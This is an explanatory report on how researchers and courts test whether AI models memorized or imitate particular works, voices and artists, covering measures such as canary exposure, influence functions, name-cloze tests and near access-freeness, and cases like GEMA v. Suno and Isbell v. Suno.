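Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, get by with two models. They divide the data at random into halves and train a target model on one half and a reference model on the other, with the same procedure. For each token of a text from the target's half, they calculate

target reference advantage = log p(token | target model) − log p(token | reference model)

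and average the results over the tokens of interest, such as the digits of a phone number. If the target gives a token a probability of 20 percent and the reference gives it 2 percent, the advantage is about 2.3. Both models can learn whatever the two halves have in common, such as the usual format of a phone number, so that knowledge cancels out.

This comparison is less direct, though, because the two models differ in all their training records and in the randomness of their training. A gap between them on one text may therefore have causes other than that text. Averages over many texts are more reliable.

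One experiment shows why a correct answer alone doesn't prove that a model memorized it. Researchers fine-tuned models on invented job applications to give each applicant's "portal number," which an unstated rule determined from six details in the application. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and memorized almost nothing, provided that training stopped when performance on new data was best. They memorized each applicant's number when the rule was too hard to learn.

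Memorization also depends on how long training lasts. In these fine-tuning experiments, it kept rising until the models had made about ten times as many passes through the data as were best for performance on new text. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 passes, although their models had begun to overfit after about five. Their scores are therefore probably higher than a more typical amount of training would have produced.

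### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example from a single trained model. The basic formula is

influence = g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example).

Each g is a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how small changes to the weights would affect the model's prediction of that text. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example also made the output more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the current weights, and its inverse corrects for some weights being able to change much more than others with the same effect on the loss.

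A large model has billions of parameters, so storing a gradient for every training example takes a lot of space. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the gradients and the Hessian. In one test with 1,000 outputs and 233,000 training examples, this cut the time to calculate all the scores from 211 seconds to 7. The method was also applied to a 70-billion-parameter model and its 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. That model is far larger than the ones Zhang and colleagues retrained, but the analysis left out the much larger set of text it was first trained on.

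Researchers usually check such estimates against real retraining with the linear datamodeling score. They pick random subsets of the training data, add up the estimated influences of the examples in each subset, and retrain the model on each one. The score is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' actual results. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes a version that retrains several times for each group of removed examples to average out the randomness.

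Recent estimates do predict something about retraining:

- With a model of 124 million parameters, Li and colleagues found that keeping more detail in the gradients substantially improved the score.
- *RL-IF* (2026) studies simulated robots that learn by trial and error. Its estimates predicted the effect of removing groups of 4,096 records much better than an older method or random guessing did. The researchers used groups because the effect of one record was too small relative to the noise.
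- Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed part of the training data from a small network. They used a related method that follows the training process step by step, and its predictions were closer to the outputs of retrained networks than the original network's outputs were.

These results concern small models or large groups of examples, so they don't establish what a large language model would have written without one particular novel. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of effects, so a set of estimates could get a perfect score even if every estimate were ten times too large.

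*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes another common check, which is whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. This has the same weakness as checking only whether a citation is correct, because a training document can state a fact without being where the model learned it.

### Copying and independent creation

Copyright law raises a similar question because it forbids copying but allows independent creation. In a 1991 ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of two poets who know nothing of each other and write identical poems. Both poems are original, "so long as the similarity is fortuitous, not the result of copying." To prove copying in the United States, the owner of a work normally has to show that the defendant had access to it and that the two works are substantially similar.

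A model trained without a work is like the poet who never read it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use this idea to define near access-freeness. For every copyrighted work, they imagine a "safe" model trained without access to it. A model is near access-free if, for every prompt x and output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × p_safe(y | x),

where k is a number of bits and a smaller k gives stronger protection. Suppose that the safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing something substantially similar to a certain poem. With k = 10, the real model's chance is at most about one in a million.

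Vyas and colleagues avoid training a separate safe model for every work by splitting the data into two parts, with each work in only one of them, and training a model on each part. For any given work, one of the two models was trained without it. They then combine the models so that an output is likely only if both models assign it a high probability. The more similar the two models' output probabilities are for a prompt, the smaller k is.

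If a user pastes in a poem and asks for a copy, the safe model will copy it too, so the definition allows the copying. Vyas and colleagues consider that reasonable, because a word processor doesn't infringe copyright when someone pastes a poem into it.

But the limit applies to one prompt at a time. Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a near access-free model can still let users extract training text word for word. A user can send a series of prompts that each reveal a few bits of the text. A single prompt can also be enough if it describes a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and no other work in the data has the same ideas. The single-prompt proof uses a training method designed to fail, so it shows that the definition guarantees too little. Cohen accepts that the definition may still give useful protection in practice.

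Cohen also cites Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's legal objection that people who copy a work can't defend themselves by arguing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Suppose a model trained on a song from the publisher's website, and the safe model trained on the same song from a fan's page. The two models may be equally likely to reproduce the song, which would mean the publisher's page was not a but-for cause, but neither model created the song independently.

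For this reason, Cohen's alternative removes the work and everything derived from it from the training data. It then guarantees that users who would rarely copy when using this "clean-room" model will also rarely copy when using the real one. The guarantee covers everything a user does with the model, including long series of prompts. It is hard to apply because developers would have to know which items in their data derive from which works.

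### What the Munich court accepted as proof

In November 2025, Munich Regional Court I ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. GEMA had asked OpenAI's chatbot simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?", and the chatbot had reproduced the lyrics in clearly recognizable form. The court held that comparing the lyrics with these outputs was enough to prove memorization, according to the judgment in the Bavarian legal database Gesetze Bayern. It ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex.

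OpenAI argued that users can provoke such outputs. As an example, it gave its model a puzzle of thirteen small tasks, such as finding another word for "without breath" and multiplying six by six. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court replied that GEMA's few simple questions were nothing like this. A model that had never trained on either song could probably have solved the puzzle but could not have answered GEMA's questions.

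On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, whose software generates music, over five songs and the refrain of a sixth. GEMA had prompted the software with each song's lyrics, its title and a general style such as "Latino Pop." Since the prompts already contained the words, only the music could be evidence of memorization. Munich Regional Court I (2026) reasoned that the prompts didn't dictate the music, because lyrics don't determine a melody, harmony or rhythm.

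Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs with thousands of prompts. The court counted 338 prompts that concerned these songs, including 176 for the German hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht." It held that repeating the same prompt doesn't steer a model toward a particular result, and it accepted one output per song as sufficient. It refused to appoint an expert on whether the model contained the songs, partly because Suno offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs.

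Choosing the best of 176 attempts makes a coincidence more likely, but the chance that a melody would follow the original through verse and refrain by coincidence is still negligible. The selection matters more when estimating how often the model reproduces a song. GEMA said it had received other infringing outputs for these songs but did not submit them, and the court considered the frequency irrelevant to whether the model had memorized the songs.

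Neither judgment relied on a comparison with a model trained without the songs. For long lyrics or a nearly identical melody, the result is hardly in doubt. The comparison would have been more useful for "Daddy Cool," where Suno's output simplified the bass riff and changed the string parts. A simpler control would be to enter the lyrics and titles of songs Suno was not trained on and check how closely the music resembled the originals.

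The court also held that memorization is copying in the legal sense, because a model that has memorized a song contains a reproduction of it, much as an MP3 file does, even though the information is spread across the weights. The question may not be settled, because the OpenAI ruling is under appeal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The Suno decision also contradicts a British court's ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI, as The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out.

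## Can an outsider detect a memorized work by altering it?

An outsider can often detect a memorized work by altering it if the work is famous. An author who can't retrain a model can still compare its response to the real text with its response to alternatives that should be equally plausible. Such tests have shown that commercial models have memorized passages from many copyrighted novels. The tests work much less well for a text that appeared only once in the training data, and they can mislead when the alternatives are less natural, newer or harder than the original.

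### Ranking a secret number

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. They then calculated how likely the model was to write the sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The inserted sentence, which they call a canary, was the most likely.

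They express such results as

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the inserted canary).

Here the exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 30, the maximum. If the number had ranked 1,000th, the exposure would have been about 20. A model that had memorized nothing would be equally likely to put the inserted number at any rank, so exposure would reach 10 in only about one test in 1,000. Without memorization, exposure is typically about 1, as Jagielski (2023) explains in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*.

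The ranking can detect memorization that isn't apparent from the model's answers. The most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0, but the canary began with 2, so a tester who only asked the model to finish the sentence could easily have missed the canary. Researchers still use exposure for this reason. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it on fine-tuned models to detect slight memorization when there is no sign of it in the generated text, and *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements.

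Rare canaries are hard to detect in a large dataset. Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's Smart Compose, a model that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on billions of word sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure, and even one they inserted 10,000 times had an exposure of only about 10. An author could hide a random sentence in a book before publication, but one copy would probably have little effect on a large model. The author would also need access to the model's probabilities to test for it.

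### Filling in the names in novels

For a book that is already in print, a tester can hide part of the text and see whether the model restores it. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) did this with 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. They took 100 short passages from each book, each containing one character's name and no other names, and replaced the name with a blank, a test they call a name cloze. One of their examples is "Stay gold, [MASK], stay gold," where the answer is Ponyboy.

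The passages contain very few clues to the names. One of the researchers tried to guess the names from the passages alone and got none right, and always answering "Mary" would have been correct 0.6 percent of the time. The table shows how often three models restored the right name.

| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% | 0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% | 0% |
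| *1984* | 57% | 30% | 0% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 49% | 16% | 13% |

BERT, an older model from Google, is a useful check because its training data is known. It scored close to zero on the leading books other than *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which Chang and colleagues found in a public copy of its training data.

But a model may not need to have memorized the exact passage. If it recognizes the book from the style or setting, it can guess the main character, which probably helps a lot with *Alice*. There is some evidence that GPT-4 recognizes books. Chang and colleagues gave it longer passages and asked when each book was first published. Its answers were off by an average of 0.6 years for the 10% of books with the highest name-cloze scores and 14.5 years for the 10% with the lowest.

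Low scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-4 restored 23.5 percent of the names in science fiction and fantasy but only 2 percent in English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. It may have trained on many books in the second group without learning them well enough to fill in a name.

### Memorized, or merely common?

Some names are easy to produce without having memorized a passage. If a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe," the reason may be that John Doe is a common placeholder name, even if that exact sentence was in the training data. In February 2026, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, proposed counting a continuation as memorized only if

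P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n,

where p is the opening and s is the continuation. P(s | p) is the probability of the continuation after its own opening, and P(s) is its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. The thresholds m and n are for the tester to choose.

Suppose a model gives each of two names a 20 percent probability after that name's own opening. After random openings, the first name averages a 5 percent probability and the second 0.01 percent. The ratios are 4 and 2,000, so with n set at 100, only the second name would count as memorized.

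Tiwari and colleagues applied this to models from the Llama and OPT families, using 5,000 random openings to estimate each average. In the largest models, 55 to 90 percent of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The percentages were highest for short names, many of them names of politicians, celebrities or countries. Even in a set of sequences that each occur only once in the training data, about 40 percent were common by this standard.

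The method was checked by retraining a small model 50 times, each time without one sequence. The ratio correlated with counterfactual memorization at 0.71. This is fairly strong for a method that requires no retraining, though the check covered only 50 sequences.

However, the ratio can also be high when the opening makes a name easy to predict without any specific source, because random openings only measure how common the name is in general. "Paris" is rare after a random opening and almost certain after "The capital of France is," so its ratio is high although thousands of documents contain the fact. Tiwari and colleagues reduce this problem by setting n from the ratios of sequences known to be easy to predict. But the right threshold differs between models, and theirs doesn't guarantee any particular false positive rate.

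An outsider would have trouble using the method on a commercial chatbot because it requires both the model's probabilities and openings that resemble the training data. Tiwari and colleagues also have not adapted it to models further trained to act as assistants.

### Picking the original out of four passages

*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that needs only the model's answers. The researchers took passages from 165 books and had Claude 2 write three paraphrases of each. They asked a model which of the four versions was the original. Models tend to favor certain answer letters, so the researchers repeated every question with the options in all 24 possible orders.

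A model might recognize an original for reasons other than memory, for example because the paraphrases sound artificial. Duarte and colleagues therefore compared books from 2021 or earlier, which the models could have trained on, with books from 2023 or later, which they could not. On the older books, ChatGPT chose the original 72 percent of the time and Claude 2.1 73 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. For the five models whose probabilities they could use, the average AUC was 0.92. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

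This comparison works only if a model that had not trained on any of the books would find the originals equally easy to spot in the older and newer ones. Duarte and colleagues checked this by giving the task to ten people, who found the original 34 percent of the time and did better on the newer books. This suggests that the older originals were not obviously easier to spot. But some of the participants were not native English speakers and may have struggled with formal, older prose, and a language model may notice differences that people miss. A more direct check would be to give the same questions to a model known not to have trained on any of the books.

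The result also depends on which model writes the paraphrases. Claude 2.1's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.88 when ChatGPT wrote them instead of Claude 2. Duarte and colleagues suggest that a model may be slightly better at recognizing text it generated itself, which would help it rule out the paraphrases.

Later tests of DE-COP were less encouraging. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) adapted it to judge single passages from books, and with GPT-3.5 it scored between 58 and 63 percent on three measures. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), it scored 0.55 on Wikipedia texts with the same model, barely better than guessing. Duarte and colleagues averaged over about 34 passages per book, which may explain much of the difference. None of these results shows how well the test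 works on current models.

### Changing the numbers in a math test

If a model has memorized the answers to a published test, it should do worse when someone changes the questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates, made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, and tested 25 models on them.

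| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% |

Most models did better on the original questions than on the altered ones. Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions may have been in the training data, but their main conclusion was that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training instead of truly reasoning.

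Many of the drops could be due to chance. Phi-3-mini's score fell by 4.3 percentage points, but its score on the originals comes from only 100 questions, so that score has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the originals as exact. Ivanova and colleagues criticized this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

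Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a significant change in only eight, before correcting for the number of tests. They also found that the altered questions contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. Accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

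Mirzadeh and colleagues had also added a seemingly irrelevant clause to each problem, which lowered scores by up to 65 percentage points. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this in March 2026 with two newer Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and with GPT-4o from the first study. The original clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, and scores again fell sharply. But many of the clauses could reasonably change the answer. One said that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers." With all such questions removed, scores fell by no more than two points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. Only 117 of 945 questions were left, so a small effect is still possible.

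A lower score on altered questions is at best indirect evidence of memorization. The evidence would be stronger if a model gave the original answer to a question whose numbers had changed, as in tests that alter documents in the context. An equal score doesn't rule out memorization, because a model that can solve both versions may still have memorized one.

### What makes the alternatives fair?

A canary avoids these problems because the researchers choose it at random. Before training, 281265017 was no more natural or difficult than the numbers they didn't choose. Published works have no such set of alternatives. Testers often use texts written after the model's training ended as the comparison, but those also differ in topic and style. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Das and colleagues in which programs that never used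 the model separated "trained" from "untrained" texts better than published detection methods did. A method can therefore score well on such a benchmark just by telling old texts from new ones.

Unpublished texts by the same author may not be a fair comparison either. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even small differences between the published and unpublished texts often led to false accusations. An author could also choose unsuitable texts on purpose to make a company look guilty.

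To show what a fair test can detect, Banaei and colleagues repeated the last part of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with new documents replacing some of the training text. The new documents came from 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document of each pair to include. They compared the resulting model with the developer's own version, which was trained on the same data apart from the replacements.

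Scientific papers left out of the new model's training still became about 4 percent more likely per token, apparently because the model had trained on similar papers. Training on a particular paper added only about 2 percent more. Without the left-out papers for comparison, a tester would have mistaken the larger effect for memorization.

The evidence was usually too weak to detect a single document that the model had seen only once. Banaei and colleagues found that, even with the developer's version for comparison, the method caught only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. For scientific papers, the method caught most of them only after the model had seen each one between four and eight times.

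However, evidence can be combined across many documents. With a close comparison model, 13 pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80 percent of the time. An outsider would not have such a model, and with an earlier published version of OLMo as the comparison, the test needed 87 pairs.

A newspaper could set up a similar test by writing pairs of comparable articles, publishing one of each pair at random and keeping the other private. It would still need the model's probabilities and a suitable comparison model, and a larger model might require a very different number of pairs. It couldn't use articles it has already published, because it can no longer randomize which ones to publish.

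### Which copy did the model learn from?

Even a fair test can't show a publisher which copy of a novel the model trained on. Chang and colleagues searched Google for ten-word strings from random passages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the strings averaged 3,074 results each. Copyrighted passages turned up in full copies of books, in reviews on Goodreads and Amazon, and in study guides. The correlation between GPT-4's name-cloze score and the number of Google results was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books.

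A model could learn much of a popular novel from quotations without training on the complete book. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the older books they tested, many of which are bestsellers. Chang and colleagues conclude that outsiders can measure how familiar a model is with a book but can't establish whether the book itself was in the training data.

A publisher could also put a different random sentence, or canary, in each copy it distributed. A high exposure for one canary would then point to that copy as the source, unless someone had reposted it. For a novel that has been quoted online for twenty years, the publisher would need other evidence, such as the developer's records of its training data.

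## Can swapping names show that an output imitates a particular person?

Swapping names can show imitation if people who haven't seen the prompt can tell the named person's style or voice from others like it. A changed output isn't enough, because a name can also change the genre, period or apparent nationality of a picture or song. If a company sells a voice with no name attached, testers have no name to swap, so they have to compare the voice with those of many different people.

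### Recognizing the artist in a picture

The experiment by Casper and colleagues described earlier comes close to such a test, though a computer program did the judging. The program usually recognized the artist named in the prompt but rarely matched a picture to an invented name. Over ten repetitions, it chose the right name more often than any other for 69 of the 70 artists, so a few easy artists don't explain the result. Its accuracy was 81.2 percent for the 250 artists with the most images in the training data, almost the same as for the original 70.

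The test used CLIP, a program that scores how well a picture fits a caption. Generators such as Stable Diffusion learn with the help of the same kind of program, so CLIP and the generator might both link a name to certain visual features even if a person would see no resemblance to the artist's work. CLIP also compared the pictures only with the artists' names, not with their work.

Casper and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with real artworks. They took one picture by each artist from Google Images and used CLIP to compare it with ten imitations of that artist and 690 imitations of the others. For 63 of the 70 artists, the real picture was significantly closer to the imitations of its own artist, even after a Bonferroni correction. But when they paired the real pictures with artists at random, an average of 16 of the 70 comparisons were still significant, when a sound test would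 have found almost none. This is probably because the test treats the ten pictures from each prompt as independent, although they resemble one another. Still, 63 is far more than 16, so the imitations seem to resemble the artists' work.

In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program can tell from a picture which artist's name was in the prompt. They wrote 500 simple prompts, such as a request for a picture of the ocean in an artist's style, and collected 1,000 longer ones from users of the image generator Midjourney. They put the names of 110 artists into these prompts and generated images from them. With some existing Midjourney pictures added, they had 1.95 million images.

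Su and colleagues found that no method they tested identified the artist more than 91 percent of the time, and all of them did worse on longer prompts. To see why, they generated pictures with and without the artist's name, using otherwise identical prompts and the same random seed. They used CLIP to measure how similar the two versions were, on a scale where 1 means that CLIP detects no difference. For the generator SDXL, the average similarity was 0.571 with simple prompts and 0.738 with longer ones, so the name changed the picture less when the prompt also specified many other things. The name also mattered less when the prompt already named another artist. An artist who tests only short prompts would overestimate how much their name affects the pictures that people usually make with it.

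Identifying which name someone typed also doesn't show that a picture resembles the artist's work. On long prompts, programs trained on generated pictures mostly identified the name better than one that had learned about style from roughly 500,000 real artworks. Training them on pictures from more generators didn't help them with a generator they hadn't seen. They seem to have learned how each generator responds to a name, which may be quite unlike how the artist paints. To show imitation, a tester has to compare the pictures with the artist's real work, as Casper and colleagues did in their second experiment.

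### Prompts that leave out the name

Swapping names alone can miss imitation, because a generator can imitate someone without responding to their name. Su and colleagues found that artists' names often made little or no difference to the output of two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, even in simple prompts. They suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data. They also warn that these generators may still be able to reproduce an artist's style if a user describes it.

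A prompt can also produce a recognizable fictional character without naming one. Luxi He and colleagues found in 2024 that the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. With no name to swap, a tester can still ask people to identify the character, or replace "plumber" with another job and see whether Mario disappears.

The big record labels used a prompt of this kind in their 2024 copyright lawsuit against Suno, the music generator from the second Munich case. The prompt described 1950s rock and roll with an "energetic male vocalist" and included the lyrics of a Chuck Berry song, but not Berry's name. *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* cites it as an example of how the labels try to show that Suno copied their recordings. However, the lyrics identify one song almost as clearly as a name would. To see how much the style description contributes,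 a tester could keep it and replace the lyrics with new ones of the same length and rhythm.

### Voices without a name

In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a ChatGPT voice called Sky that many listeners thought sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced a computer program in the film *Her*. Johansson said she had turned down the company's offer to be the voice of ChatGPT. OpenAI stopped offering Sky but said the voice belonged to a different actress using her natural speaking voice.

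No user had typed Johansson's name to get the Sky voice, so a name swap was impossible. Instead, speech researchers at Arizona State University kept Sky fixed and changed the person they compared it with, using recordings of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than those of 98 percent of the others, but Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's were often closer.

A similarity score means little without such a reference population. Two American actresses of about the same age will have a lot in common, so the other 600 are needed to tell whether a given score is unusual. Johansson's was fairly unusual, in the top 2 percent, but that still leaves about 12 of the 600 who sound at least as much like Sky as she does. If the sample is typical, the same would be true of about 200 in every 10,000 actresses. Even the top score would not show that OpenAI had copied that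 person, because someone has to rank first.

Johansson's rank also depends on the population chosen for comparison. She would probably have ranked higher if the researchers had compared Sky with 600 randomly chosen adults, half of them men, and lower if they had used only actresses whose voices people describe as warm and slightly husky. The fairest population is the people a company might have hired for the same job.

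Researchers could test whether the ranking detects copying by cloning the voices of 20 consenting actresses and checking how often each clone is closest to the actress it came from. If this nearly always happens, the results for Hathaway and Russell are good evidence that Sky is not a clone of Johansson. If clones often end up closer to someone else, the results are weak evidence either way. Neither outcome would show whether OpenAI chose its actress because she sounded like Johansson, since that would require the company's casting records.

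David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, makes a similar complaint in *Greene v. Google*. He claims that the male voice in podcasts generated by NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, imitates his own. Google says the voice is based on a professional actor whom it paid. The case has returned to state court after a period in federal court.

Google's explanation suggests a comparison that the analysis of Sky lacked. A tester could measure how close Greene's voice is to the NotebookLM voice and to the actor's natural voice. If the two scores are about the same, the actor's voice alone can explain the resemblance. If NotebookLM sounds clearly more like Greene than the actor does, something must have moved the voice toward his. Google might have trained the model on his broadcasts, but it might also have asked the actor to sound like a public radio host, or trained the model on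 other hosts. The reference population should therefore consist of radio hosts, who tend to share a way of pausing and stressing words that most other men don't have.

Sometimes the origin of the voice is much clearer. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say that the company Lovo obtained recordings from them under false pretenses and sold AI versions of their voices under invented names. Choosing a different invented name in Lovo's software would change the voice, but it would not show whether the first voice was Lehrman's. In 2025 a federal court dismissed trademark and copyright claims but allowed a right of publicity claim to proceed, as de Leon (2025) reports in *Federal Court Dismisses Trademark and Copyright Claims Over AI Voice Clones*. The right of publicity is a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity, such as their name, likeness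 and, in many places, voice.

### The songs in *Isbell v. Suno*

A much larger publicity case relies on typing musicians' names into Suno. On August 31, 2026, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, the rock singer David Lowery, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle sued the company in federal court in Boston. They want to represent a class of musicians. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) lists songs that Suno generated from little more than a name. Each song came with a short description and a cover picture.

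The table shows some of these songs. The last column is a rough judgment of whether the prompt's words could have suggested the style to a system that knew nothing about the musician.

| Prompt | Alleged output | Could the words alone suggest it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Isbell | Americana with fingerpicked acoustic guitar | Probably not |
| Camper Van Beethoven (Lowery's band) | Quirky late-1980s alternative rock with some accordion and fiddle | "Quirky," perhaps, but not the rest |
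| Guy Forsyth | Blues-rock with a male singer | Probably not |
| Ed Calle | Latin jazz, in one case with saxophone between the lines | Partly, since "Calle" is a Spanish word |
| Jon Langford | Punk mixed with country, from two versions of Suno | Probably not |
| Israel Kamakawiwo'ole | Hawaiian instrumentals with a ukulele | Yes, since the name is Hawaiian |
| Maria Schneider Orchestra | Spacious orchestral jazz | Partly, because of "Orchestra" |

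Isbell's own song, "Paper Bell," had what the plaintiffs call his "characteristic clear male vocals and country twang," according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*.

The plaintiffs call the name "the proof of causation" because nothing else went into the prompt. The name did make a difference, at least for the group. Langford's name does not suggest country punk, and it seems unlikely that Suno produced that mixture twice by chance. The evidence for Kamakawiwo'ole is much weaker, because an invented Hawaiian name might also have produced a ukulele. Casper and colleagues included invented names for this reason. The plaintiffs' lawyers also chose these examples from a larger collection, and they knew whose name was in each prompt when they described the results.

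It is harder to determine what the name does inside the system. The plaintiffs call it a "retrieval key" that gives access to what the model has learned about one performer. Suno says the model never receives the name. In a motion in early November, it said that its software translates names into general style tags. "Duran Duran," for example, becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock," as Klein (2026) reports in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*. Suno had already said that it deliberately doesn't use artists' names as a category in its training data.

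The plaintiffs themselves show a message in which Suno replaces Taylor Swift's name with "Pop," "Country," "Country Pop" and "Synth-Pop." They argue that Suno must recognize Swift to do this. That is true of the software that writes the tags, but it could use a simple list of names and genres, so the replacement doesn't show that the part of the system that makes the music has stored anything about her. The plaintiffs also say that the filter misses many names, and Suno's explanation wouldn't apply in those cases.

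Most of the songs fit both accounts. For example, the closest the plaintiffs come to a matched pair is two rappers from Chicago. Common's legal name, Lonnie Rashid Lynn, produced reflective hip-hop with soul samples, while Chief Keef's name produced drill, a bleaker kind of rap that he helped to make popular. This difference rules out a system that associates both names only with Chicago rap, but the tags "conscious hip-hop" and "drill" would have produced the same contrast.

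Some outputs contain details that no list of genres would include. A prompt consisting of Michael Jackson's name led to two songs called "Glovebox Moonwalk," with lyrics that mention a glove and the moonwalk and a white glove on the cover. The title of his song "Smooth Criminal," entered without his name, led to a picture of a man in a white suit like the one Jackson wears in the video. So some part of Suno's system connects these words with Jackson. That part may not be the one that produces the sound, because a language model could write lyrics about the moonwalk without the singer sounding like him. The same objection applies to songs in which the singer repeats the name from the prompt. The filter also had not caught Jackson's name, so the example doesn't test what happens once Suno has replaced a name with tags.

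The song for the salsa singer Hector Lavoe does test this. According to the plaintiffs, Suno rejected his name but still generated a salsa song that imitated his bright, slightly nasal voice. If the voice is like his, either the tags were enough to produce it or the name had an effect despite the filter. To find out which, someone would have to generate salsa songs without entering Lavoe's name and ask people who don't know the prompts whether the singer sounds like him.

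### The amended complaint and version 6

On November 24, 2026, sixteen more musicians and estates joined the class action against Suno, including The Chicks and the estate of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón, bringing the number of named plaintiffs to 20. Their addition also responded to Suno's objection that the original four could not sue under the laws of states where they don't live or on behalf of musicians who have died. Houghton (2026) describes the changes in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*.

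The amended complaint also covers version 6, which Suno released in September. Suno says it built this model from scratch using only music licensed from partners such as Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe. The plaintiffs allege that it still accepts their names. "Franz Nicolay" reportedly produced folk-punk led by an accordion, and "Willie Colón" produced salsa with a trombone and his name in the lyrics. The plaintiffs argue that a record company's license covers recordings but not the performer's identity. A Suno spokesperson said that its current models turn artists' names into general descriptions of musical characteristics.

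If both sides are right about the facts, version 6 is an interesting case. Suppose the licensed music includes nothing by Nicolay. The model would then have no recordings of his to imitate, but the software that rewrites the prompt could have learned from ordinary text that he plays the accordion. It could pass on "accordion-led folk-punk," and the model could produce this from what it knows about accordions and folk-punk. The output would depend on Nicolay's name without depending on his music. (The licensed catalogs might include his recordings, of course, and only Suno and its partners can easily check.)

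On November 25, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss the case "in light of the amended complaint," as The Tokyo Ticker (2026) explains in *Your voice is not a genre*. The motion was directed at the original complaint, which the amended one had replaced the day before. The court has not ruled on Suno's arguments, and Suno can make them again, though some of the coverage made the denial sound like a victory for the musicians. Earlier that month, the estate of Elvis Presley had filed its own lawsuit against Suno in California, combining publicity and copyright claims, according to Henderson (2026) in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*.

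### A test that would separate the two accounts

An experiment with three kinds of prompt could show whether Suno's names do more than its tags. A tester would enter

- the artist's name,
- the tags that Suno substitutes for that name, and
- the name of another artist for whom Suno substitutes the same tags.

The tester would generate many songs from each prompt and play them to listeners who know the genre but haven't seen the prompts. For each song, the listeners would choose which of four artists it sounds most like. The four would be the artist under test and three similar artists whose names the tester never entered. A listener guessing at random would choose the artist under test 25 percent of the time.

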